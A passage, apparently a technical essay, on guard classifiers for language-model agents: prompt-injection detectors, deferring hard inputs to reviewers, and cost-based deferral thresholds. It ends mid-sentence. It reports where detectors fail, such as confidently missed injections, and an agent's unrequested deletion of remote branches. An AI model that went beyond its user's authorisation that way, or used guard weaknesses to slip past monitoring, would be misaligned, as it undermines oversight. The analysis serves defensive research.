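# Hard inputs and guard classifiers: when a decision should be handed on, and where to draw the line

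## What a guard classifier decides, and the case for handing some decisions on

A guard classifier, or guard, is a program that scores how likely a text or proposed action is to do harm. Other software then uses the score to allow or block the input. Developers put guards around large language models because the models still answer some harmful requests and follow some planted instructions despite their safety training, and because adding a guard requires no change to the model. Guards are usually small and fast, and they make mistakes. A common proposal for limiting the damage is to let the guard decide the easy inputs and pass the hardest ones to a stronger model or a person.

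Many guards look for prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants to give an AI agent instructions. An agent that reads email or web pages for its user will see text that strangers wrote, and it cannot tell from position alone whether text is an instruction or just data. A prompt-injection detector therefore reads each tool output (whatever a calendar, mailbox or database returns to the agent) before the agent does, and software drops the outputs that look like attacks.

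Other guards check an agent's actions before it takes them. A coding agent runs commands on its user's machine, and the obvious safeguard is to ask the user before each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that takes over most of those approvals. In one incident the company logged, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The classifier should block that command, since the user may have meant only the local copies. No attacker was involved, so "harmful" has to cover an agent's overreach as well as an outsider's malice.

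### From score to action

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a user asking a banking agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated." A detector named PIGuard gives the message a score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly an injection. Because the score is above the threshold, which is 0.5 by default, software drops the message. The agent then cannot finish the task, although nothing malicious happened.

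In a small classifier, the score comes from the last layer of the network, which assigns each class a positive number and makes the numbers sum to 1. A general-purpose language model can also produce a score. Liu asked two such models whether a tool output was trying to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the start of the reply as the score. Either kind of score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequencies. For example, about nine in ten of the inputs that score 0.9 should be harmful.

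The software can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful input that it allows, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it allows. A wrong block is a harmless input that it blocks, and the wrong-block rate is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Papers on detectors mostly call these false negatives and false positives. Raising the threshold lowers the wrong-block rate and raises the miss rate.

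Adjusting a detector's threshold to reduce wrong blocks can leave it catching few attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5 while wrongly blocking about 3% of harmless inputs. When the threshold was adjusted to cut wrong blocks to 1%, it caught only 12.8%. PIGuard did even worse on the tool outputs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, which was enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks because one dropped output can ruin a whole task. With wrong blocks held to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injected outputs. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did much better on the same benchmark, flagging 0.6% of harmless outputs by default and catching 69.4% of injections with wrong blocks held to 1%.

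Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, but the share of blocked inputs that are harmless depends on it heavily. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates this for a fine-tuned detector. When one input in ten is an injection, 89.3% of the inputs the detector flags are injections. When one in a thousand is, a ratio the benchmark treats as realistic, the figure falls to 7.0%, so an operator who blocks every flagged input mostly blocks ordinary users. That is a reason to take a second look at some flagged inputs, even if the guard misses no attacks.

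### Deferral, and how to count its errors

Deferral adds a third action. Instead of allowing or blocking an input automatically, the software passes it to a reviewer, which can be a stronger model or a person. The simplest arrangement replaces the single threshold with two limits. The software allows inputs that score below the lower limit, blocks those that score above the upper one, and defers those in the deferral band between them.

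Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that guards for agents need this middle option because a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" combines the question of whether an action is harmful in itself with the question of whether this user wants it now. Their example is a guard that labels both writing to a scratch file and deleting everything under the home directory "unsafe". Many agent actions are acceptable or not depending on the user's intent, and they would have the guard ask about those.

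The standard formal description comes from work on image classifiers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f assigns a label to an input x. The selection function g returns 1 if the system should use that label and 0 if it should abstain. Usually g compares some measure of confidence with a cut-off. Two quantities then describe the pair:

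- Coverage is E[g(x)], the share of inputs that the classifier decides itself.
- Selective risk is E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)], where y is the true label and ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the error rate on the inputs that the classifier decides itself.

Lowering coverage generally lowers selective risk, provided that the classifier tends to be more confident on inputs it gets right. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had an error rate of 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 79%.

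The idea of letting a classifier abstain is much older than deep learning. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit Chow's 1970 paper with the model in which a classifier abstains whenever the expected penalty for answering exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. Franc and colleagues take the term "selective classifier" from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep networks.

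Selective risk leaves out what happens to an input after the classifier abstains. This matters for a guard because someone still has to allow or block the input. Suppose a guard receives 1,000 inputs, decides 900 of them and gets 9 wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1%. If a reviewer decides the other 100 and gets 20 wrong, the system makes 29 errors. Its system risk, the error rate over all inputs with the reviewer's errors included, is 2.9%. Whether deferral helped depends on how many of those 100 inputs the guard would have got wrong alone, which these measures don't show. Deferral removed 15 errors if the guard would have got 35 wrong, but added 8 if it would have got 12 wrong, and selective risk is 1% in both cases.

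System risk also has a weakness, because it counts a miss and a wrong block as equal. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a guard that allows everything has an error rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 100%. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call the selective-risk formulation insufficient for security because errors are not equally harmful and reviewers are imperfect. As an illustration, they assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong block, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. The 29 errors above would then carry a total penalty of 29 if all were wrong blocks and 2,900 if all were misses.

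### The argument for deferring hard inputs

A hard input is one that the guard is much more likely to misclassify than its average input, whether or not the guard's score reflects this. The case for deferring hard inputs depends on four premises.

1. On some inputs the guard errs often. This is false if the guard's errors fall at about the same rate on every sort of input.
2. Software can recognise these inputs before it acts on them. This is false if the guard is as confident when it errs there as when it is right, and no other signal sets the inputs apart.
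3. An error on them costs more than a review. This is false if mistakes are cheap to undo, or if reviews are slow or expensive enough to outweigh them.
4. The reviewer does better on them than the guard. This is false if the reviewer, faced with the same inputs, errs as often or in a more costly direction.

The conclusion is that software should defer these inputs.

Stated this loosely, the premises do not guarantee that deferral is worthwhile. Suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and a review a loss of 1, and that the guard errs on 30% of the hard inputs and the reviewer on 25%. The premises all hold, but each review prevents an average of 0.05 errors, which avoids a loss of 0.5 and adds a loss of 1. Deferral is worthwhile only when the reduction in error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the loss from a review.

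The first premise, that a guard's errors cluster, is the safest of the four. With wrong blocks held to 1% on both benchmarks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo but 10.4% of those in BIPIA, which tests attacks hidden in emails, tables and code.

Recognising the cluster in advance is harder. When Lan and colleagues ran the same detector on 47,611 inputs, most of them from BIPIA, it missed 93.2% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.011, which means the guard rated them almost certainly harmless, so a deferral band in the middle of the scale would not catch them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Send a SCOUT First*. They write that an ordinary cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute passes some of its inputs to one that takes more, "inherits the cheap detector's mistakes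 wherever it is confident".

Whether the third premise holds depends on the deployment and the type of error. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another route, so interrupting a person to prevent it would hardly be worthwhile. In Liu's setting, a dropped tool output means the user's task fails. Misses can be worse than either, since nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

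The fourth premise can't be taken for granted. There are good reasons to expect it to hold in some settings, since a person may know what they meant by "clean up", and a larger model may understand a disguised instruction that a small classifier cannot. But Lan and colleagues' reviewer, the language model GPT-5.5 at a threshold chosen to avoid misses, wrongly blocked 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the sample used to set that threshold. People can make the opposite error and let dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a company study in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%.

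*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a small experiment that illustrates all four premises. The guard was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. It screened 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless before they reached a small language model. With a single threshold of 0.5, the system answered 17 of the harmful prompts and blocked 27 of the harmless ones. A second version allowed prompts scoring below 0.3 and blocked those scoring 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the language model wrote an answer, and Jev scored that answer before release. Jev reviewed 79 answers this way. The system then blocked 10 harmless prompts and answered 40 harmful ones.

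The published counts let us separate the reviewed prompts from the rest. On the 891 prompts that were not reviewed, the system made the same 15 errors (1.7%) with or without the review step. Three of these were harmless prompts that the language model appeared to decline. On the other 79 prompts, the single threshold made 29 errors and the review made 35. So the guard did have hard inputs, and its scores identified them well, since these 8% of prompts accounted for about two-thirds of its errors. But review raised the system's error rate from 4.5% to 5.2%. It removed 17 wrong blocks and added 23 misses, which is a bad trade if a miss is worse than a wrong block.

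Some of those misses may not be real misses, because they were counted by the label on the prompt, and a weak model can give a harmless answer to a harmful question. When one author read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts, 6 were harmless. This was also a hard test of the fourth premise, because the reviewer was the guard itself and saw only the answer, without the prompt.

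## What makes an input hard

Guards make more mistakes on some inputs than on others, which is the first premise of the argument for deferral. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) ran six published guards on five sets of labelled prompts and computed each guard's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the guard catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.738 on WildGuardTest, which includes many disguised requests, but 0.441 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. ShieldGemma scored 0.512 on WildGuardTest and 0.703 on ToxicChat. F1 depends partly on how common harmful prompts are, but both guards were tested on the same prompts, so that can't explain why each did better on a different set, and how hard an input is must depend partly on the guard.

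The rest of the difficulty comes from the input, or from the rule that defines what counts as harmful. The table lists four sources of difficulty, and more than one can apply to the same input.

| Source of hardness | Example | What would remove it | Does deferral help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested rule | A question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents | A clearer rule | Only if the reviewer has the authority to settle the rule |
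| Missing information | A command to delete branches on a remote server, after the user said only "clean up old branches" | More context | Yes, if the reviewer knows the missing fact or can find it out |
| Limit of the model | A request for tips on aiming in a video game, wrapped in a story about a sharpshooter | A better model | Yes, if the reviewer understands the input better |
| Distribution shift | A spreadsheet with an instruction in one cell, sent to a guard tuned on chat messages | Newer data | Yes, if the software notices the shift and the reviewer can cope with it |

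### Contested rules

Suppose 70 of 100 qualified people call a prompt harmful and 30 call it harmless. The guard has to give one answer, so it will disagree with at least 30 of them. Most benchmarks don't show this disagreement because they store only one label per prompt and score the guard against it.

They also tend to use few raters. If three people drawn at random from that group label the prompt, they will all agree 37% of the time, making the prompt look uncontested. About 22% of the time, most of the three will choose the answer that only a minority of the group holds. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) note in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. To capture the disagreement, they had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of the 104 who had done the work carefully.

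In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) similarly asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about prompts written to be moderately or fairly harmful, and the self-harm question in the table was one of the contested ones. Some of the disagreement was systematic. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. But such traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, partly because most of the variance was between prompts.

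Ferrao and colleagues provide the most useful measurement for guards because they chose prompts that were hard for guards to classify. They trained three small classifiers on part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and harmful prompts, and ran them on the rest. They kept prompts whose average harm probability across the classifiers was between 0.35 and 0.65, which is roughly what a deferral band in the middle of the scale would catch. Six university students then labelled these prompts on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", without seeing the original labels or each other's answers. After the researchers removed unusable annotations, 1,724 remained, covering 1,275 prompts. Of these prompts, 225 had labels from more than one student.

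On those 225 prompts, with the scale reduced to safe or harmful, the students' agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's κ, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two labels were equally common, two students would disagree on 22.5% of prompts. This gives a rough floor for a guard's disagreement with people. When a share m of people hold the minority view on a prompt, two people picked at random disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which lies between m and 2m. So a guard that always gave the majority's answer would still disagree with between 11% and 22.5% of individual judgments.

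The students also gave 27.5% of the prompts a different label from the one in WildGuardMix, changing 15.2% of all the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. An evaluation that used the original labels would therefore count many defensible answers as errors. These figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, since Ferrao and colleagues selected difficult prompts. They also don't show that people disagree more inside the band than outside it, because the students labelled only prompts inside it.

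A clearer rule can remove some of this disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents (over 300 lines for harassment) that explain how to label borderline cases, such as fictional threats with no real target. Pairs of language models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000 with the short definitions, while the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 with the long ones. The largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold.

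People gained less from the long documents. Three annotators given the same document failed to agree unanimously on non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. The annotators' rates were much lower for harassment (43) and hate speech (23). Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rule. The models' consistency is useful, but it doesn't make the rule right. Someone still had to decide that fictional threats don't count, and some people will continue to disagree with that decision.

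Deferring a contested input to one more person mostly adds one more opinion. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, annotators often disagreed about whether a model's response was harmful, with an average κ of 0.31. A fifth rater decided the disputed cases and called 57 harmful and 86 safe, but a different person in that role might have divided them differently. Deferral helps more when the reviewer is in charge of the rule and can turn the decision into a ruling for later cases.

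### Missing information

Sometimes everyone agrees on the rule, but the input doesn't contain the fact that the rule depends on. For example, a guard that screens prompts doesn't receive the model's reply, so it can't determine whether the reply will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares labels for prompts alone with labels for whole exchanges on 1,050 prompt-response pairs. The prompt label matched the exchange label on 63% of pairs when a language model judged the exchanges, and on 57% to 61% when two people did. Most mismatches were prompts labelled malicious that received safe responses.

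Part of that gap exists because the two labels measure different things, not because of uncertainty about one fact. A company might want to block a request for a bomb recipe even if the model would refuse it. Berlin and Swanda therefore give each conversation one label for harmful intent and another for harmful content, and let each operator choose which to act on. A guard meant to prevent harmful content will make some errors that training cannot remove if it classifies prompts alone.

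When an input is hard because context is missing, deferral helps if it supplies that context. A stronger model that receives the same text as the guard may guess the missing fact better, but it still has to guess. Deferral can even remove information, as in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, where the review step judged the model's answer without the prompt that had led to it.

### When the missing fact is the user's consent

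Permission is a special kind of missing information, because the user can create it by answering. Suppose the software asks, "May the agent delete these branches from the server?" The user's reply authorises or forbids the deletion, rather than predicting the correct label. A classifier can only guess what the user would reply. Even if it guesses correctly 99% of the time, its guess isn't permission, just as guessing that a neighbour would lend you their car doesn't mean they have lent it to you.

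On this one question, the user is a better reviewer than any model could be. A larger guard, or one trained on more data, would guess more accurately but still wouldn't have the right to decide. This supports Chen, Hu and Wang's proposal that guards for agents should be able to ask the user.

Users have often consented already. Someone who has told the agent that it may delete any merged branch doesn't want to be asked again before each deletion. When the user has given a standing permission like this, the guard only has to work out whether it covers the action. That can be difficult, and auto mode's classifier sometimes gets it wrong, but these are errors of interpretation, which a better model can reduce.

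The objection is weaker when the user has only approved similar actions before. Ten approvals to delete local branches suggest the user would approve an eleventh, but they are poor evidence about branches on a shared server, which colleagues may be using. Circumstances may also have changed since the last approval. Guessing one person's judgment from information about them is also hard. Li and colleagues found that adapting models to individual raters made their predictions of harm ratings more accurate but left considerable room for improvement. The comparison is loose because a harm rating isn't consent.

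The argument from consent therefore applies only where no earlier instruction settles the matter and the permission is the user's to give. If the branches belong to a colleague, the user's "yes" isn't enough. The argument also doesn't show that asking is always worth the interruption. When an action is easy to undo, a user may reasonably prefer an agent that acts on a good guess and occasionally has to restore a branch.

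### Limits of the model

Many hard inputs are hard only for the guard. The video game request in the table is one of the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues' classifiers were unsure about. It casts the model as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future, but it names the game and is about how to aim in it. The annotator labelled it completely safe.

To see how many errors better training could fix, Ferrao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to describe a user's intent and then label the prompt. They collected the 518 errors it made on three sets of prompts, then ran three other versions of the model, trained by different methods, on the same prompts. At least one of the three gave the correct label for 66% to 73% of the errors, depending on the set. In many of the errors the first model had accepted a cover story, and in others it had reacted to alarming words in a harmless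 request.

That figure overstates how much is fixable. With only two possible labels, at least one of three random guesses would be right 87.5% of the time. The figure also leaves out any new errors that the other versions made. The best version raised average F1 across the five benchmarks from 0.792 to 0.836, which is better evidence and suggests that a real share of the errors came from training. About 30% of the original errors remained in all three versions. These included requests with both harmful and harmless uses, where the difficulty may be missing information or a contested rule.

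A stronger reviewer should help with errors of this kind, but a larger model isn't always a stronger reviewer. GPT-5.4, which Ferrao and colleagues used without extra training, averaged 0.815 on the same benchmarks, less than their best small model. There may also be inputs that no small guard can handle. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can be reliable. They acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways.

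### Distribution shift

A guard can also fail because its inputs have changed. Attackers invent new ways to disguise attacks, and developers connect agents to new tools whose outputs are unlike anything in the training data. Training the guard on newer examples fixes this until the inputs change again.

A shifted input differs from an ambiguous one because the guard may have no doubts about it. A classifier that has seen only cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out when a classifier should abstain if it faces both kinds of input. Their optimal rule is to abstain when

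(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − p_max(x)) + c_out · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in.

Here p_max(x) is the true probability of the most likely label among familiar inputs like x. The ratio P_out(x) / P_in(x) is the likelihood of x among unfamiliar inputs divided by its likelihood among familiar ones. The constant c_in is the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input, and c_out is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one. The first term measures doubt about the label, and the second measures how unfamiliar the input is.

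Suppose that both costs are 0.1 and the most likely label has a probability of 99%, but the input is five times as likely among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. The first term is then 0.008 and the second is 0.5. Their total is well above 0.1, so the classifier should abstain, although a rule based on confidence alone would accept the input.

The rule requires an estimate of how unusual each input is. Narasimhan and colleagues obtain this estimate either from existing detectors of unusual inputs or from unlabelled data that a deployed system has collected. They tested the method on images. The problem is harder for guards, since an attacker can make a malicious input look familiar. Deferral helps only with the shifted inputs that the software detects, and only if the same shift doesn't also mislead the reviewer.

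### Five parts of the gap between a real and an ideal classifier

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) offers a more formal way to sort a classifier's failures. It compares the classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but abstains on its errors first. If a guard is right on 90% of all inputs, the ideal version makes no errors at any coverage (the share of inputs it decides itself) up to 90%. At a higher coverage c, it must accept some errors, and its accuracy is 0.9/c. The gap Δ(c) is the ideal accuracy minus the real one. If the real guard is 96% accurate at 80% coverage, where the ideal version is 100% accurate, the gap is 4 percentage points.

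They show that, with high probability, the measured gap is no larger than the sum of five parts:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes(c) + ε_approx(c) + ε_rank(c) + ε_stat + ε_misc(c)

- **Bayes noise** is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, given what those inputs show. If η(x) is the probability that the correct label for x is "harmful", it is the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). A prompt on which labels split 70 to 30 contributes 0.3.
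- **Approximation error** is how far the classifier falls short of that best possible classifier on the accepted inputs.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It is zero if the classifier accepts the ones on which it is most likely to be right.
- **Statistical noise** comes from measuring performance on a limited number of examples. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many examples.
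- **Slack** covers practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

Contested rules and missing information both appear as Bayes noise, although they need different remedies. This noise is irreducible, as Rabanser and Papernot call it, only while the rule and the input stay the same. For example, showing the guard the user's earlier instructions changes the input and can reduce the noise. The model's limits appear as approximation error, and distribution shift appears as slack. Ranking error makes hard inputs difficult to identify, which is the concern of the second premise, but it doesn't make inputs hard.

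The five parts set an upper limit on the gap but don't divide it exactly. They can overlap, and one change can affect several of them. For example, a larger model can both make fewer errors and rank its answers better. The analysis counts a miss and a wrong block as equally bad.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the parts mostly on images and artificial data. Larger networks came closer to the ideal than small ones, and every network did worse on images that people had labelled inconsistently. The gap also grew as the researchers corrupted the test images more heavily.

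In a smaller experiment with language models, they averaged the gap over all levels of coverage. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap was 0.107 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute the difference to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are clear to people but too difficult for the models.

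Temperature scaling, the most common form of calibration, made the stated probabilities more accurate in the experiments but left the gap almost unchanged. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, the confidence becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the difference between the two raw scores. A larger d gives a higher confidence whatever T is, so the inputs stay in the same order of confidence, and at any given coverage the classifier accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors. With more than two classes the order can change, but it rarely does. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order.

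Temperature scaling can't repair ranking error in a guard that only separates harmful from harmless inputs. Rabanser and Papernot write that this kind of order-preserving calibration reduces approximation error but doesn't change the gap itself. Other kinds of calibration can change which inputs a guard should defer, because they can correct low and high scores by different amounts. Suppose that 40% of the inputs scoring 0.05 are harmful, and 95% of those scoring 0.70. Before calibration, the first group's score looks more certain. Calibration moves the scores to 0.40 and 0.95, which keeps their order but makes the first group the less certain one.

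## Where the boundary lies when the probabilities are right

If 40% of a group of inputs are harmful, what the software should do with them still depends on how bad a miss, a wrong block and a review each are, which the third premise compares. The comparison is easiest if we assume that the guard's score p is the true probability that an input is harmful and that the reviewer never errs. Neither is true of real guards and reviewers, but together these assumptions isolate the effect of how bad each of the three is.

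Let C_M be the penalty for a miss, C_B the penalty for a wrong block and C_R the penalty for a review. The running example uses Lan and colleagues' illustrative values, C_M = 100, C_B = 1 and C_R = 0.5.

This scheme assigns zero cost to correct decisions, which is fine as long as each error's cost is measured relative to the correct decision. C_M is therefore how much worse it is to allow a harmful input than to block it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people easily measure the entries of a cost table from different baselines. He also notes that refusing a fraudulent card payment can be beneficial because it may lead to an arrest. If blocking an attack has a similar benefit, C_M should include it, because allowing the attack loses that benefit.

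### Without a reviewer

Allowing an input costs p · C_M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) · C_B. The two are equal at

p = C_B / (C_M + C_B),

which is 1/101, or about 0.01, in the running example. The software should block everything above that, even an input that is 98% likely to be harmless, because allowing it costs 2 on average and blocking it costs 0.98. Elkan makes the same point about a large card payment, which a bank may rationally refuse although it is probably legitimate. Doctors reason this way too. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria when malaria is not very probable, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

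### With a reviewer

A review costs C_R whether or not the input turns out to be harmful, and a reviewer who never errs adds no further cost. Allowing is cheaper than a review when p · C_M < C_R, and blocking is cheaper than a review when (1 − p) · C_B < C_R. If a review is cheap enough to be worth using at all, the software should therefore:

- allow the input if p < C_R / C_M
- block it if p > 1 − C_R / C_B
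- defer it if p lies in between.

This is a version of Chow's 1970 rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) presents a form in which every error costs 1 and abstaining costs c, with c below 0.5. The classifier abstains when p is between c and 1 − c, a band symmetric around 0.5. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives a short proof that holds for any costs. Each input adds its own amount to the total expected cost, so choosing the action with the lowest expected cost for each input also minimizes the total.

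In the running example, the lower limit is 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. The table shows the expected loss of each action at five values of p.

| p | Allow | Block | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Allow |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Block or defer |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Block |

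Review reduces expected loss the most at p = 1/101, where allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of 0.99 and review lowers it by 0.49. The input most in need of review is therefore one to which the guard assigns a 99% probability of being safe. At p = 0.5, review gives no reduction, because blocking has the same expected loss. Blocking is the right automatic decision there, even though the input may seem more doubtful and half of such blocks will be wrong.

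### What a symmetric band would do

Suppose a developer defers inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 because probabilities near 0.5 seem uncertain. The software then allows an input at p = 0.3, at an expected cost of 30, when a review would cost 0.5 and a block 0.7. The band also sends the reviewer some inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 that the software should block, but that mistake adds at most 0.1 to the expected cost per input.

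An invented batch of 10,000 inputs shows how these costs add up. Of these, 9,000 have a harm probability of 0.001, 800 have 0.02, 150 have 0.3 and 50 have 0.9. On average, 115 are harmful.

| Policy | Misses | Wrong blocks | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer from 0.005 to 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 950 | 1,380 |
| Defer from 0.005 to 0.995 | 9 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Block above 0.01, no reviews | 9 | 894 | 0 | 1,794 |
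| Defer from 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 7,005 |

The narrow symmetric band is much worse than a well-placed threshold with no reviewer. It sends none of the inputs worth reviewing to the reviewer and allows 61 harmful inputs that the other policies stop.

The wide symmetric band does almost as well as the best policy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that one confidence threshold for both labels can't express unequal costs. The wide band has this problem, because it sends inputs at p = 0.9 to review even though blocking each one would have an expected cost of only 0.1. This makes little difference here because there are only 50 such inputs, but during a wave of obvious attacks, the same policy would fill the reviewer's queue with inputs that need no review.

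### How the limits move

The next table changes one cost at a time from the running example, with C_B fixed at 1.

| C_M | C_R | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | no band | no band |

Cheaper reviews widen the band at both ends, while a higher C_M lowers only the lower limit. The upper limit separates review from blocking, and neither can lead to a miss if the reviewer is perfect. A team that has become more worried about attacks should therefore allow fewer inputs automatically, but it has no reason to block more of them automatically unless the reviewer can also let attacks through.

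Small changes to the lower limit can greatly change the number of reviews because most traffic scores low. In the invented batch, lowering the limit from 0.005 to just under 0.001 raises the number of reviews from 950 to 9,950.

A guard with uninformative scores can put all its traffic in the band. If it can't distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, and 2% are harmful, it should give every input a score of 0.02, and the rule then defers everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports something close to this for a guard that scored 125 agent actions. When a miss counted as worse than a false alarm, the policy with the lowest loss was to "escalate almost everything", and the guard could avoid every miss only by flagging nearly all the harmless actions. Those actions were adversarial or ambiguous, so ordinary traffic would probably need fewer reviews.

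*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers that sort IT support tickets. It set the cost of a wrong routing at five times that of a deferral. In seven of its set-ups with prompted language models, the fixed break-even rule deferred every ticket. This kept weak confidence scores from causing automatic errors, but it also meant that the classifier routed no tickets. For the four classifiers trained for the task, thresholds chosen using separate data did reduce the modelled cost.

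### When no input is worth reviewing

The band is empty if the lower limit is at or above the upper one. There is a range of inputs worth deferring only if C_R/C_M < 1 − C_R/C_B, which rearranges to

C_R < C_M · C_B / (C_M + C_B).

In the running example, a review is worth using only if it costs less than 100/101, or about 0.99. Above that, the best policy is the single threshold at 1/101. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derives the same bound and calls it the harmonic mean of the two error costs, but it is half the harmonic mean. When the two error costs are equal, the bound is half the cost of an error, which is why Chow's rule needs c below 0.5.

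However large C_M is, the bound can't exceed C_B, because the software could always block the input instead of sending it for review. So the danger of an attack can't by itself justify a burdensome review. The justification has to come from the loss from blocking harmless inputs, which is usually small in Claude Code.

The cost of a review may also depend on whether the input is harmful. Reviewing a harmless input makes a user wait, whereas delaying an attacker is not a concern. Pietraszek's model allows for this difference. With a cost of 0.5 for reviewing a harmless input and 0.1 for a harmful one, the lower limit stays at about 0.005, but the upper limit rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Deferring becomes more attractive for inputs that are probably harmful, because most of their reviews have the lower cost.

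An operator can also calculate the break-even cost of a review from overall results instead of using a formula for each input. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets the average cost of a deferring system equal to that of a single threshold and solves for the cost of a review. In the invented batch, the band's 950 reviews reduce the cost of errors from 1,794 to 905, or by 0.94 per review, so the policy beats the single threshold if a review costs less than 0.94.

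But this is an average, so it can hide reviews that add more loss than they prevent. If each review adds a loss of 0.9, the policy still beats the single threshold, with a total loss of 1,760 against 1,794. The total would fall to 1,730 if the software blocked the 150 inputs at p = 0.3 instead of sending them for review, because reviewing each one prevents a loss of only 0.7.

### Limits for people who cannot price a review

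Many operators can't say what a review is worth. Franc and colleagues note that the costs may come in different physical units, and Pietraszek found that the cost of abstaining had a large effect on how many inputs his classifiers left undecided. He therefore proposed two models that don't need this cost:

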